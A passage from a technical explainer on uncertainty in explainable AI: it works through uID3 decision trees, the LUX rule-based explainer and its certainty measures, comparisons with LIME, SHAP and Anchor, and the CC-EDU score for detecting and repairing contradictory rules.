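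6. Test abstention. Let the model skip its most uncertain cases and see how accurate it is on the rest, using each estimate in turn, their total, and the entropy of a single ordinary network.

Abstention tests whether the uncertainty estimates are useful, but gives little evidence of whether the two numbers measure different things. On ImageNet, most of the methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tried scored within 0.03 of each other, and few did better than a single ordinary network. Evidential networks were better at flagging their own errors, but they also made more of them, so they lost their advantage when the score counted overall accuracy.

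These checks are worth running on the data that the model will face in use, because the methods ranked substantially differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in nine of that benchmark's 13 tasks. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) provides 13 partly artificial datasets for comparing general-purpose methods. The true uncertainties in these datasets are known, so researchers don't have to infer them from changes in accuracy.

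The third step also allows a more direct test of the epistemic estimate, which is to sort the test cases by the estimate from the model trained on a quarter of the data and measure how much lower the full-data model's loss is in each part of the list. If the estimate measures uncertainty that more data can reduce, the improvement should be largest where the estimate is highest. If the aleatoric estimate predicts the improvement just as well, there is little reason to show users two numbers.

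## Carrying a model's uncertainty into a rule

A rule that explains a refused loan normally ends in the word "refuse", whether the model gave the applicant a 51% or a 99% chance of default. Bobek and Nalepa (2021), in *Introducing Uncertainty into Explainable AI Methods*, proposed a way to attach the model's doubt to the rule. They point out that an explanation can only be as good as the prediction it explains, and that LIME, SHAP and Anchor leave the user to judge how good that is. Their method, LUX, grows a small decision tree around the case and takes the explanation from one of its branches. (The figures below that the paper doesn't report are our own calculations, many of them from its data.)

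### Information gain with uncertain readings

A decision tree sorts cases by one feature at a time until each case reaches a leaf, which gives a prediction. LUX builds its trees with uID3, an algorithm that Bobek and Misiak published in 2018 for data whose values may have probabilities attached, such as readings from a phone's sensors.

uID3 modifies an older algorithm, ID3, which splits the records on the feature with the largest information gain, the average fall in entropy:

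$$\mathrm{Gain}(A) = H(X) - \sum_v \frac{|X_v|}{|X|}\, H(X_v).$$

Here $X$ is the set of training records, and $X_v$ contains the records with value $v$ for feature $A$. For the vibration sensor at the second factory, the gain was 0.730 bits.

With uncertain readings we can't simply count the records that have each value. uID3 replaces the share of records with an average probability over the $k$ records:

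$$P_{total}(A = v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} P_t(A = v).$$

If three machines certainly run at high speed and a fourth does so with probability 0.6, then $P_{total}(\text{speed} = \text{high})$ is 3.6/4 = 0.9. Class labels can be uncertain too. uID3 averages their probabilities in the same way and uses the averages in the entropy:

$$H_U(X) = -\sum_c P_{total}(C = c)\log_2 P_{total}(C = c),$$

$$\mathrm{Gain}_U(A) = H_U(X) - \sum_v P_{total}(A = v)\, H_U(X_v).$$

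When every reading and every label is certain, these are the ordinary formulas again.

### Fourteen machines

Bobek and Nalepa illustrate uID3 with 14 records of machines, some of which are at risk of a crash. A number after a value is the probability of that value, and values without a number are certain.

| Row | Speed | Temperature | Load | Oil | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high 0.5, low 0.3, normal 0.2 | high | high | low | yes |
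| 2 | high | high | high | low | yes |
| 3 | high 0.7, normal 0.2, low 0.1 | high | high | normal | no |
| 4 | low | normal | high | normal | no |
| 5 | low | low | normal | normal 0.3 | no |
| 6 | low | low | normal | low | yes |
| 7 | normal | low | normal | low | no |
| 8 | high | normal | high | normal 0.6, low 0.4 | yes |
| 9 | high | low | normal 0.4 | normal | no |
| 10 | low | normal | normal | normal | no |
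| 11 | high | normal | normal | low | no |
| 12 | normal | normal | high | low 0.4 | no |
| 13 | normal | high | normal | normal | no |
| 14 | low | normal | high | low | yes |

Three readings have a probability below one and no listed alternative. Load and oil each have only two possible values, so we can give the missing probability to the other value. In row 5, for instance, oil is low with probability 0.7.

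The formulas also do not specify which records belong to $X_v$ when a reading is uncertain. We can reproduce the published tree by putting each record in the group for its most likely value and using the average probabilities only as weights.

For speed, the weights are 5.2/14 = 0.371 for high, 5.4/14 = 0.386 for low and 3.4/14 = 0.243 for normal. Six machines most likely run at high speed, and three of them are at risk, so the entropy of this group is 1 bit. Two of the five low-speed machines are at risk (0.971 bits), and none of the three normal-speed ones (0 bits). Five of all 14 are at risk, which gives 0.940 bits before the split. The gain is therefore

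$$0.940 - 0.371 \times 1 - 0.386 \times 0.971 - 0.243 \times 0 \approx 0.194.$$

The table below compares this calculation with two alternatives. One treats the most likely values as certain and uses plain counts. The other divides each uncertain record between the groups in proportion to its probabilities.

| Feature | Plain counts | Average probabilities as weights | Records divided between groups |
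|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.165 | 0.194 | 0.111 |
| Oil | 0.152 | 0.138 | 0.210 |
| Load | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Temperature | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Speed has the largest gain in the middle column, so the tree splits on it first. Normal-speed machines are all safe and need no further split. For the low-speed machines, oil is the best next feature by a wide margin. For the six high-speed machines, load has a gain of 0.256 and temperature 0.207, so the tree splits on load. With plain counts, the gain for load would be only 0.191 and the tree would split on temperature instead, so one doubtful load reading, in row 9, is enough to change the tree.

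How we handle doubtful records matters even more. If we divide them between groups, oil replaces speed at the top of the tree. The normal-speed group looks perfectly safe only because row 1, a machine at risk, counts fully as high-speed despite a 20% chance that its speed was normal. Dividing the records seems more faithful to the data because it uses all the listed probabilities. Tsang, Kao and colleagues found in *Decision Trees for Uncertain Data* that trees built on numerical features can be much more accurate when they use a value's whole distribution instead of a summary such as its mean. Their setting differs from these 14 rows, but the result suggests that uID3 gives up some information for simplicity.

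### From a branch to a certainty

Each branch of the finished tree becomes a rule. Bobek and Nalepa define its certainty as the product of the probabilities along the branch and the accuracy of the leaf:

$$U(B) = \mathrm{Acc}(B)\prod_i P_{total}(A_i = v_i).$$

Under one rule, a machine with high speed and high load is at risk. Three of the five records that meet these conditions are at risk, so the leaf's accuracy is 0.6. In the published tree, the two steps of the branch have confidences of 0.94 and 0.93. The rule's certainty is the product of these three numbers, 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.6 ≈ 0.52, or 0.528 with unrounded factors.

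The two confidences don't match the formula, though. Read literally, $P_{total}(\text{speed} = \text{high})$ is the frequency of high speed, 0.371, and the three frequencies for speed must add up to 1. But in the published tree, all three branches from speed have a confidence of 0.94, which is the average probability of each speed reading's most likely value. Twelve readings are certain and the other two have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, so the average is 13.2/14 = 0.943. The 0.93 for load is the same kind of average, 5.6/6.

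Using the figure's version makes sense because the literal formula would give a rule about a rare situation a low certainty even if the rule were always right. The certainty of the crash rule, for example, would be 0.371 × 0.767 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17, mostly because few machines run at high speed under high load.

Here are all five rules with the figure's version. The last column is a conversion that Bobek and Nalepa apply to the certainty.

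| Rule | Records | Leaf accuracy | Certainty | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed: no risk | 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| High speed, normal load: no risk | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| High speed, high load: risk | 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Low speed, normal oil: no risk | 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Low speed, low oil: risk | 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

The second rule has a certainty of 0.88, even though it rests on a single machine. With a uniform prior, as for the coin of unknown bias, the probability that the next machine is safe is only 2/3 after one safe machine. Neither factor in the product depends on the number of records, so a rule's certainty doesn't reflect how much evidence supports it.

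The averages also spread the doubt about speed over both branches, although both doubtful readings belong to machines that most likely run at high speed and all the readings in the normal-speed branch are certain. If we instead average the certainty within each branch, the first rule rises to 1.00 and the crash rule falls to 0.867 × 0.92 × 0.6 ≈ 0.48.

Multiplying the certainty of a reading by the accuracy of the leaf also treats doubt about the reading as doubt about the conclusion. Suppose a new machine has a high load and low oil, and its speed is high with probability 0.7 and low with probability 0.3. Both speeds lead to a leaf that predicts risk, so the probability of risk according to the tree is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.62. The product is only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which would be the probability of risk only if the machine were certain to be safe at low speed. The product is best used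 as a rough score for ranking rules, not as the probability that the prediction is right.

### Certainty factors

Bobek and Nalepa store the rules as tables in a format called XTT2, which a program can execute. XTT2 expresses uncertainty with certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1 that rule-based systems attach to their conclusions. In this scheme 1 means certainly true, −1 certainly false, and 0 no evidence either way. The conversion from a certainty $p$ is

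$$cf = 2p - 1.$$

They chose this format partly because users can edit certainty factors without knowing any probability theory. An engineer who knows the machines might delete the crash rule, which has a factor of 0.06, or raise its factor. A low factor can also trigger a request for help from a person. Their earlier paper, *Incomplete and Uncertain Data Handling in Context-Aware Rule-Based Systems* (2014), adapts certainty-factor arithmetic to programs that respond to their user's current situation.

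They say that the conversion has no formal basis and only captures a simple intuition. The intuition fails for a machine known from thousands of records to have a 50% risk, which gets a factor of 0, the value for having no evidence. It also fails when there are three possible outcomes. A rule whose prediction is right 45% of the time then gets −0.1, which would count against the prediction even if each of the other outcomes had a probability below 30%. Within a list of rules for a yes-or-no outcome, the conversion preserves the ranking, because a higher certainty always gives a higher factor.

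### Accuracy of the trees

A tree that accounts for uncertain data might also predict better. Bobek and Nalepa repeat results from the 2018 work on uID3, where the task was to recognize people's emotional state from physiological readings in a heavily distorted dataset.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| uID3 | 49.71 |
| Naive Bayes | 49.55 |
| J48 (a standard decision tree) | 48.96 |
| Hoeffding tree (a tree for data streams) | 46.42 |
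| Random forest | 42.91 |
| ZeroR (always predicts the most common class) | 21 |

uID3 comes first, but its lead over the standard tree is 0.75 percentage points, and the table has no error bars. Even with 1,000 test cases, the sampling error of an accuracy near 50% would be about 1.6 points. It is also odd for a random forest to do so much worse than a single tree. Bobek and Nalepa themselves claim only that their method was no worse than methods that use just the most likely values, and they say that it doesn't drastically improve accuracy. In their view the gain is in transparency, since each branch records how reliable its data were.

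### Growing a tree around one prediction

uID3 needs probabilities for its readings or its labels, and most datasets have neither. LUX gets them from the black-box model, since most classifiers return a probability along with each class. It explains a prediction in four steps.

1. Choose the $K$ training cases nearest to the case in question, making sure that they include both classes.
2. Run the black-box model on these neighbours and label each with the probabilities that the model returns.
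3. Grow a uID3 tree on the labelled neighbours.
4. Send the original case down the tree. The branch that it follows is the explanation.

The true outcomes play no part in this, because the tree has to imitate the model even where the model is wrong. The first step leaves a gap in the 2021 paper. Its formula for the neighbourhood,

$$N(x^{(i)}, K) = \{x^{(k)} \in X : d(x^{(i)}, x^{(k)}) \le D_i^{(K)}\},$$

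just takes every case that is no farther away than the $K$-th nearest, $D_i^{(K)}$ being the distance to that one. If all the nearest cases belong to one class, nothing in the formula brings in the other. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, made this step explicit by taking an equal number of neighbours from each class, and also changed the way the tree chooses its splits.

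The labels' probabilities affect where the tree splits. Suppose a feature divides four neighbours into two pairs, and the model gives default a probability of 0.9 for each member of one pair and 0.1 for each member of the other. With plain labels, the pairs are "default" and "repay", and the split has a gain of 1 bit. With average probabilities, the gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If the model's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the gain would still be 1 bit with plain labels, but only 0.029 bits with average probabilities. LUX therefore gives a higher gain to splits that separate cases the model classifies with confidence than to splits where the model's probabilities are similar on both sides.

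LUX also uses the model's probabilities to calculate what a leaf reports, averaging them where an ordinary tree would count labels (Bobek, 2022, *Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Industry 4.0*). If three neighbours in a leaf have probabilities of default of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, LUX reports a 70% probability of default, where an ordinary tree would report 100%.

The result is again an XTT2 table, so an expert can combine it with other rules. Bobek and Nalepa give the example of an explanation that water boils at a certain temperature and pressure. The tree can't learn how the two are physically related from a handful of neighbouring cases, but the expert can add a rule that excludes impossible combinations.

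### The two-feature example

Bobek and Nalepa demonstrate LUX on an artificial dataset with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes. They train two black-box models on it, a support vector machine (SVM) and a set of boosted decision trees (XGBoost), and explain the SVM's prediction at the point (1.0, 0.0).

This point follows the branch $x_2 < 0.25$, then $x_1 \ge 0.30$. The leaf gives class 1 a probability of 0.87 and class 0 a probability of 0.13. Both steps have a confidence of 1.0 because the positions of the neighbours are known exactly. The product in the certainty formula is therefore 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.87 = 0.87, which is the average in the leaf.

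This average can be far from the model's probability for the case itself. The paper lists 11 neighbours in order of distance, all of which fall in this leaf. The nearest, at (0.94, 0.01), has a probability of 0.48 for class 1. The four nearest average 0.57, and all 11 average 0.75. To reach 0.87, the leaf must also contain many cases farther away with higher probabilities for class 1. The user therefore gets a confident rule for a point close to the model's decision boundary.

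The paper's LIME example explains the same point and starts from a probability of 0.52 for class 0, which leaves 0.48 for class 1, the same as for the nearest neighbour. LUX therefore appears to predict the class with the lower model probability. But the paper doesn't identify the model LIME was explaining. Its Anchor example also covers much the same region as the LUX rule and reports that 96% of cases there have the same label as the explained point, which suggests that the label is class 1. An SVM's label can disagree with its probabilities near the boundary, since software often fits the probabilities in a separate step. Whichever label the SVM assigned, 0.87 is a poor summary of its confidence at this point.

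An easy remedy is to print the model's probability for the case next to the average for the leaf. If the two differ widely, the user can see that the rule describes the neighbourhood better than it describes her case. Bobek and Nalepa planned a more thorough remedy, which gives more weight to neighbours that are more similar to the case.

### Is the confidence unique to LUX?

Bobek and Nalepa compare the form of four methods' explanations for this point. LIME and SHAP give no measure of confidence in their explanations, but LUX does, which Bobek and Nalepa describe as unique among the four.

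The claim is right about LIME and SHAP as they present them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, who also created LIME, make the same criticism of it: its explanations give no indication of how faithful they are. (Repeated runs can measure some of LIME's sampling error, but its standard output doesn't show it.)

The claim fails for Anchor. The explanation that the LUX paper prints for it is the rule $x_2 \le 0.29$ and $x_1 > -0.17$, with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.45. Precision is the probability that the black-box model $f$ gives the same label to a randomly altered case $z$ as to the original case $x$, provided that $z$ meets the conditions $A$ of the rule:

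$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\big).$$

Coverage is the share of all altered cases that meet the conditions. Anchor builds its rule one condition at a time. For each candidate, it generates cases that meet the conditions, runs the model on them, and keeps sampling until it has enough evidence that the precision is above or below a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. It accepts a rule only if the precision exceeds the threshold with high probability. This is a stricter kind of confidence in the explanation than anything in LUX, because it measures how well the rule predicts the model's output and allows for sampling error.

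The two numbers measure different things. Suppose we apply both methods to the rule that the bank refuses applicants with debts above €8,000 and income below €2,200, using the same applicants for each, all of whom meet the rule's conditions.

| Model's probability of default for these applicants | LUX leaf | Anchor precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for everyone | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 for everyone | 0.55 | 1.00 |
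| 1.00 for 70% of them, 0 for the other 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the first two rows, the rule matches all of the model's decisions, and the only uncertainty is about the applicants. Anchor's precision is the same for both rows, while LUX shows that the model is much less sure in the second. In the last row, the model is certain about every applicant, but the rule mispredicts 30% of the model's decisions. LUX gives this leaf 0.70, the same value as in the first row.

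So the LUX number mixes the uncertainty of the prediction with the error of the surrogate, and a user can't separate them. The leaf already contains the information needed to report both the average probability and the share of neighbours whose label matches the rule. These would be 0.70 and 100% in the first row, and 0.70 and 70% in the last. The share would still be too high if it came from the same neighbours used to build the tree, so it is better to hold some of them back to calculate it.

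### Consistency and stability

The paper also compares LUX with LIME and SHAP numerically, on the same artificial dataset. It uses two measures from InXAI, the group's own toolkit, and omits Anchor because both measures need feature importances, which Anchor doesn't give. LUX had better average scores than LIME and SHAP on both measures, but its scores varied widely from point to point. On stability, they varied much more than those of LIME and SHAP.

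Consistency compares the explanations of different models for the same case, here the SVM and XGBoost. Bobek, Bałaga and Nalepa (2021), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Ensemble Explanations*, define it as

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + \max_{a,b}\lVert \Phi_a - \Phi_b \rVert},$$

where $\Phi_a$ is the list of feature importances that explains model $a$. Identical explanations score 1. But two models can use different features to reach a prediction, and a faithful explainer should then give different explanations. An explainer that always returned the same list would have perfect consistency and explain nothing. Bobek and Nalepa recognize part of this problem when they say that consistency has more to do with the models than with the explainer.

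The score also depends on how a rule is turned into importances. Bobek and colleagues give a feature an importance of 1 if the rule uses it and 0 if it doesn't. The LUX paper doesn't state how LUX's rules were coded, but if it used the same coding, any two rules that use both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would count as identical, even if they have different thresholds and predict different classes. Rules that differ in one feature would score 0.5. With only two features, this coding alone could produce both a high average and a wide spread. It could also put LUX at a disadvantage, since LIME's weights are often small and so can't differ by much.

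Stability is meant to check that similar cases get similar explanations. The idea comes from Alvarez-Melis (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, where the measure is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, among the points near a case. A high value there is bad. InXAI turns the ratio over:

$$\hat L = \max_{x_j \in N_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}{\lVert \Phi_i - \Phi_j \rVert + 1},$$

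so that a high value is good, which is how Bobek, Mozolewski and Nalepa (2021) use it in *Explanation-driven model stacking*. The formula still takes the maximum, however, and the maximum now picks out the best-behaved neighbour. Suppose two neighbours are both 0.1 away from a case, one with an identical explanation and the other with an explanation that differs by 1. Their ratios are 0.1 and 0.05, and the score is 0.1, exactly as if both had agreed. A minimum would have caught the disagreement. If the toolkit computes what the paper prints, a good score is weak evidence of stability.

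Bobek and Nalepa attribute the spread in consistency to points near the decision boundary, and the spread in stability to regions where the classes are mixed, or possibly to too large a neighbourhood. Both explanations are plausible, and both are a problem for users, who are most likely to want an explanation for a borderline case.

The 2021 evaluation doesn't report fidelity, the most basic test of a surrogate, and it includes no experiment with people. It shows that the method runs and that its output contains a number the other explainers lack. It uses one artificial dataset, which can't show whether that number helps anyone judge an explanation.

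### Which uncertainty reaches the rule

LUX derives everything it passes on from the class probabilities of a single trained model. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's terms, these probabilities estimate aleatoric uncertainty and leave out epistemic uncertainty. A model trained on ten similar borrowers can therefore lead to the same trees, rules and leaf averages as one trained on 1,000.

The aleatoric estimate is only as good as the model's calibration. Bobek and Nalepa treat the model's certainty as an approximate probability, and it is worth checking that approximation on held-out data before using it in an explanation, particularly for an SVM or a neural network.

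An ensemble would let a rule carry some epistemic uncertainty as well. One could fit a single tree to the ensemble's average probabilities, then average each member's predictions separately within each leaf. If four members have leaf averages of 0.86, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.88, the rule can report 0.87 with little spread. Leaf averages of 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.66 also have a mean of 0.87, but reporting their range, 0.66 to 0.97, would show the user that the members' predictions differ widely for this group. This takes little extra computation once the ensemble is trained, but as with any ensemble, the members can share the same mistake.

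None of this covers uncertainty about the explanation itself. Bobek's 2022 talk lists the neighbourhood, the model and its labels as uncertain in LUX, but a rule's certainty doesn't reflect uncertainty about the neighbourhood. With 20 neighbours the tree might split at debts of €8,000, and with 50 it might split on income instead, and each rule would come with its own seemingly reliable certainty value. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, treat the choice of neighbourhood as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty, because several neighbourhoods can be equally reasonable and still produce different rules for the same case.

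## Finding and repairing rules that contradict each other

LUX explains each case separately, so nothing ensures that its rules for two similar applicants agree. Bobek and Nalepa first tried to make the rules more stable by changing how LUX chooses neighbours and grows its tree. Bobek and Mozolewski then worked on detecting and repairing the contradictions that remain. (The worked examples about loans are our own calculations.)

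### Neighbourhoods of real cases

Two other explainers, LORE and EXPLAN, also grow a decision tree around a case, training it partly on artificial cases. According to its software page, *LOcal Rule-based Explanation*, LORE returns a rule, counterfactual rules and an importance score for each feature.

Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Rule-based Explanations*, object that this creates "phantom branches", parts of the tree that contain no real cases. A counterfactual from such a branch might describe a 20-year-old with 15 years in her job. Generating cases at random also makes the explanations unstable. In their example, five runs on the same case gave different explanations.

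Their new version of LUX builds the neighbourhood mainly from training data:

1. Take the training cases nearest to the case in question, with an equal number from each class that the black-box model predicts.
2. Add more cases from around the boundary between the classes.
3. Find dense clusters in the training data, and add the whole of any cluster that already has a member in the neighbourhood.
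4. If necessary, generate some artificial cases to balance the classes and to fill in areas where the model is unsure. LUX counts the model as unsure about a case if its confidence is more than one standard deviation below average. With an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the cutoff is 0.70.

The paper's abstract says that LUX doesn't generate data, which is too strong given the last step. According to the current documentation, LUX's main fitting function generates artificial cases by default but leaves the dense clusters out. Anyone who wants explanations based only on real cases has to change the settings.

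LUX also needs a sensible measure of distance between cases, which is easier to find for a table with a few columns than for images or text. In *Local Universal Rule-based eXplainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) describe the software as designed particularly for tabular data.

### New splits and counterfactuals

To choose a split, LUX now multiplies each feature's information gain by its average absolute importance according to SHAP or LIME:

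$$\mathrm{Gain}^{LUX}(F) = \mathrm{Gain}(F) \times \mathrm{Imp}(F).$$

Suppose a split on income has a gain of 0.30 bits and a split on debts has a gain of 0.25, but their SHAP importances are 0.10 and 0.20. LUX multiplies gain by importance, which gives 0.03 for income and 0.05 for debts, so it splits on debts. This weighting favours features that the black-box model relies on over features that separate the neighbours slightly better.

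LUX can also use oblique splits, which combine two features in one condition. If a model refuses everyone whose debts exceed four times their monthly income, an oblique split can express the diagonal boundary in one condition, while an ordinary tree needs many single-feature thresholds to approximate it. LUX fits a straight line to the two most important features and uses it if it has a larger gain than the best ordinary split.

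LUX also uses the same tree to find the counterfactual. It looks for leaves where most cases have a different class and returns the nearest real case in them. It can instead return the most central case of the nearest such group.

In an iris example on the LUX package page, the rule for one flower is that a petal length of at least 5.15 cm means class 2. The counterfactual is a flower with a petal length of 5.1 cm, which the tree puts in class 1. However, the standard iris data list that flower as class 2. The black-box model may still put it in class 1, but the published procedure doesn't check this, because it uses the majority class in the leaf. Running the model on the counterfactual before presenting it would show whether the model and the tree agree.

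### The comparison with LORE, EXPLAN and Anchor

Bobek and Nalepa compared the four explainers on 57 real datasets, explaining about 10% of the test cases in each. They ranked the explainers on every dataset, with 4 for the best and 1 for the worst, and averaged the ranks.

| Measure | LUX | EXPLAN | LORE | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 3.40 | 2.47 | 2.54 | 1.58 |
| Simplicity (fewer features in the rule) | 3.53 | 2.10 | 1.57 | 2.84 |
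| Stability | 3.31 | 1.31 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Coverage | 2.93 | 1.25 | 2.89 | 2.93 |

The paper reports that LUX's lead was statistically significant for fidelity and simplicity, but not for stability or coverage. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On credit-g, a dataset of loan applicants, LUX had an average fidelity of 0.80, while the other three methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.81.

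LUX also agreed best with SHAP, but this is weak evidence in its favour because LUX uses SHAP to choose its splits. It produced the most representative counterfactuals on all the datasets, which is similarly unsurprising because it returns real cases. The results for fidelity and simplicity are more informative because LUX's design does not guarantee them.

### What became of the uncertain labels

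The 2021 version of LUX calculated entropy from the black-box model's probabilities, but the formula in the 2023 paper only counts how many neighbours have each label. Taken literally, the formula ignores the model's uncertainty, although the paper says the tree includes it.

The software seems to have kept the uncertain labels. It requires a model that outputs probabilities, and its default entropy component is called "UncertainEntropyEvaluator". The iris example is stronger evidence, because its rule for class 2 has a confidence of 0.9833409059468439. By our calculation, a share of counted labels could equal that number only if there were more than 2,000 cases. The whole dataset contains 150 flowers, so the figure is almost certainly based on the model's probabilities. The rule's confidence therefore still mixes the model's uncertainty with the rule's own errors.

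### Two good rules that disagree

Suppose LUX uses the rule "if debts exceed €8,000, refuse" to explain why the applicant with €9,000 of debts, €2,000 a month and one year in her job was refused. For another applicant it gives the rule "if debts are below €12,000 and time in the job exceeds three years, approve". Each rule is right for its own applicant and for most people like them, but someone with debts of €10,000 and four years in the job meets the conditions of both rules.

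According to Bobek and Mozolewski, such conflicts between rules arise because a printed rule omits the neighbourhood it came from, so users may apply it to cases far outside that neighbourhood. Ideally the explanation would show where the rule is valid, but they think this is rarely feasible when there are many features.

They instead measure how much the rules conflict. Let $C_i$ be the set of records that meet the conditions of rule $R_i$, and $N_k(i)$ the $k$ nearest neighbours of the case that $R_i$ explains. The overlap of two rules in this neighbourhood is the number of neighbours that both cover, divided by the number that at least one covers:

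$$O_{ij} = \frac{|C_i \cap C_j \cap N_k(i)|}{|(C_i \cup C_j) \cap N_k(i)|}.$$

The rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and $O_{ij}$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Because the formula counts actual records, two rules that overlap only where there are no data don't count as contradictory.

The strength of a disagreement also depends on how similar the rules are:

$$\mathrm{disagree}(R_i, R_j) = O_{ij}\,(0.5 + 0.3\,F_o + 0.2\,\mathrm{Conf}_p),$$

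where $F_o$ measures how far the rules use the same features and $\mathrm{Conf}_p$ is a term for their confidence. The score, called CC-EDU (Conflict-Conditioned Empirical Disagreement under Uncertainty), adds up the disagreements with all contradictory rules from the neighbourhood and divides by $k$:

$$\text{CC-EDU}(R_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathrm{contr}_i(R_i, R_j)\,\mathrm{disagree}(R_i, R_j).$$

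Here $\mathrm{contr}_i$ is 1 for a contradictory pair and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the refusal rule covers six of the applicant's ten nearest neighbours, the approval rule covers five, and three neighbours are covered by both. Together the rules cover 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 neighbours, so the overlap is 3/8 = 0.375. One rule uses debts, and the other uses debts and time in the job. If $F_o$ is the share of these features that both rules use, it is 0.5. Without the confidence term, the disagreement is 0.375 × (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.244. If one other rule conflicts to the same degree and the rest don't conflict, the score is 2 × 0.244/10 ≈ 0.049.

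It isn't clear what the confidence term does. The paper defines it for rules that predict the same class, but the score includes only rules that predict different classes, so read literally, the term never has any effect. The paper's explanation suggests the authors meant it to apply to conflicting rules. If it did, and had its maximum of 1, the example's score would rise from 0.049 to 0.064. The code is public, so users can check which version it computes.

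### Narrowing the offending rule

Bobek and Mozolewski repair a conflict by training a single-split decision tree on the neighbours that both rules cover. They add the split to the rule as an extra condition if the rule would still cover the case it was meant to explain. They do this only if the shared neighbours make up at least a fraction $\delta$ of those the rule covers. In the example, the shared neighbours make up 3/6 = 0.5.

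Suppose the three shared neighbours earn €1,900, €2,600 and €2,900 a month, and the black-box model refuses only the first. The best split is on income, at about €2,250, so the refusal rule becomes "if debts exceed €8,000 and income is below €2,250, refuse". It still covers the applicant, who earns €2,000. If the other three neighbours it covered all earn less than €2,250, the refusal rule now covers four neighbours and shares one with the approval rule. The overlap falls from 0.375 to 0.125.

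This example assumes that the tree learns from the black-box model's decisions. The paper refers only to "conflicting predictions", but both rules cover every shared neighbour, so the rules' own predictions can't be used to distinguish these neighbours.

Bobek and Mozolewski also claim that narrowing a rule can never raise the score. This is wrong, because the overlap is a ratio. If the new condition excluded one shared neighbour and all three unshared ones, the refusal rule would cover two neighbours, both shared, and the overlap would rise to 2/5 = 0.4. The score would rise with it if the condition used a feature already in the rule. Such increases are probably uncommon, since the split is meant to separate the shared neighbours, but recomputing the score after each change is still worthwhile.

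### Results on six datasets

Bobek and Mozolewski generated one LUX rule per case on six standard datasets. They varied $k$ from 5 to 100, along with LUX's own neighbourhood-size setting, and averaged over 1,350 configurations. To calculate F1, a measure of predictive accuracy with a maximum of 1, they let all the rules vote on each case, with votes weighted by confidence.

| Dataset | CC-EDU before | CC-EDU after | F1 before | F1 after |
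|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.0068 | 0.0059 | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| Iris | 0.0218 | 0.0189 | 0.876 | 0.886 |
| Credit-G | 0.0250 | 0.0226 | 0.805 | 0.806 |
| Sonar | 0.0572 | 0.0540 | 0.639 | 0.642 |
| Pima | 0.0245 | 0.0217 | 0.846 | 0.842 |
| Wine | 0.0169 | 0.0152 | 0.546 | 0.546 |

The repair reduced contradiction on all six datasets, by 10.58% on average, so about nine-tenths of the measured contradiction remains. F1 rose by an average of 0.12%, which is too small to count as an improvement, especially as the results have no error bars.

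Part of the fall in CC-EDU could come from the formula itself. When a narrowed rule gains a condition on a new feature, it has less in common with the other rule, so $F_o$ falls. In the loan example, $F_o$ would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, which lowers the disagreement by about 8% even if the new condition excludes nobody. Reporting the overlap separately would show how much of the conflict has been removed.

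The thresholds $\tau$ and $\delta$ also didn't exclude any overlap. Both were 0.01, which the paper describes as requiring an overlap of at least 1%, and with at most 100 neighbours, a single shared neighbour is always at least 1%. Bobek and Mozolewski acknowledge that they didn't test how sensitive the results are to the thresholds or to the weights 0.3 and 0.2.

A more serious problem is that they describe F1 as "predictive fidelity" but calculate it against the true labels. Fidelity means agreement with the black-box model, including its mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 100 applicants. Rules that reproduce all its decisions get 90% of the true outcomes right, while rules that differ from the model only on five of its mistakes get 95% right, even though they explain the model less well. The experiment therefore shows that narrowing the rules hardly changed how well they predict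 the true labels, but it doesn't show that the rules stayed faithful to the model. Scoring the same votes against the model's outputs would test this.

The paper also doesn't report how many cases the rules cover after the repair. A rule that covers only its own case rarely contradicts other rules, but it gives the user little information. A fall in CC-EDU is more convincing if coverage stays about the same.

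### Expert rules for a coal-mining machine

Bobek and Mozolewski also tried the method on a shearer, a machine that cuts coal underground. A random forest predicted its operating state, such as cutting to the left or standing still, from sensor data that included its position and motor currents. LUX extracted rules from the forest, and the researchers added existing rules written by experts. When a LUX rule conflicted with an expert rule, they allowed only the LUX rule to change.

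They measured contradiction over the whole test set instead of near each case, and lowered both thresholds to 0.001. Average CC-EDU fell by 68.99%, from 0.0297 to 0.00921, and F1 rose by 15.31%. The effect is much larger than on the benchmark datasets, but it comes from one application, and the paper gives only the relative change in F1.

The rise in F1 suggests that the edited rules describe the shearer better. They may describe the random forest worse, because the repair changes the explanation but not the forest. An engineer would want to know if the forest has learned something that contradicts the experts, but after the repair, the rules could agree with the experts while the forest still makes the same mistake. For safety monitoring, it seems better to show the engineer the conflicts first, and to narrow a rule only after checking what the forest predicts for the disputed cases.

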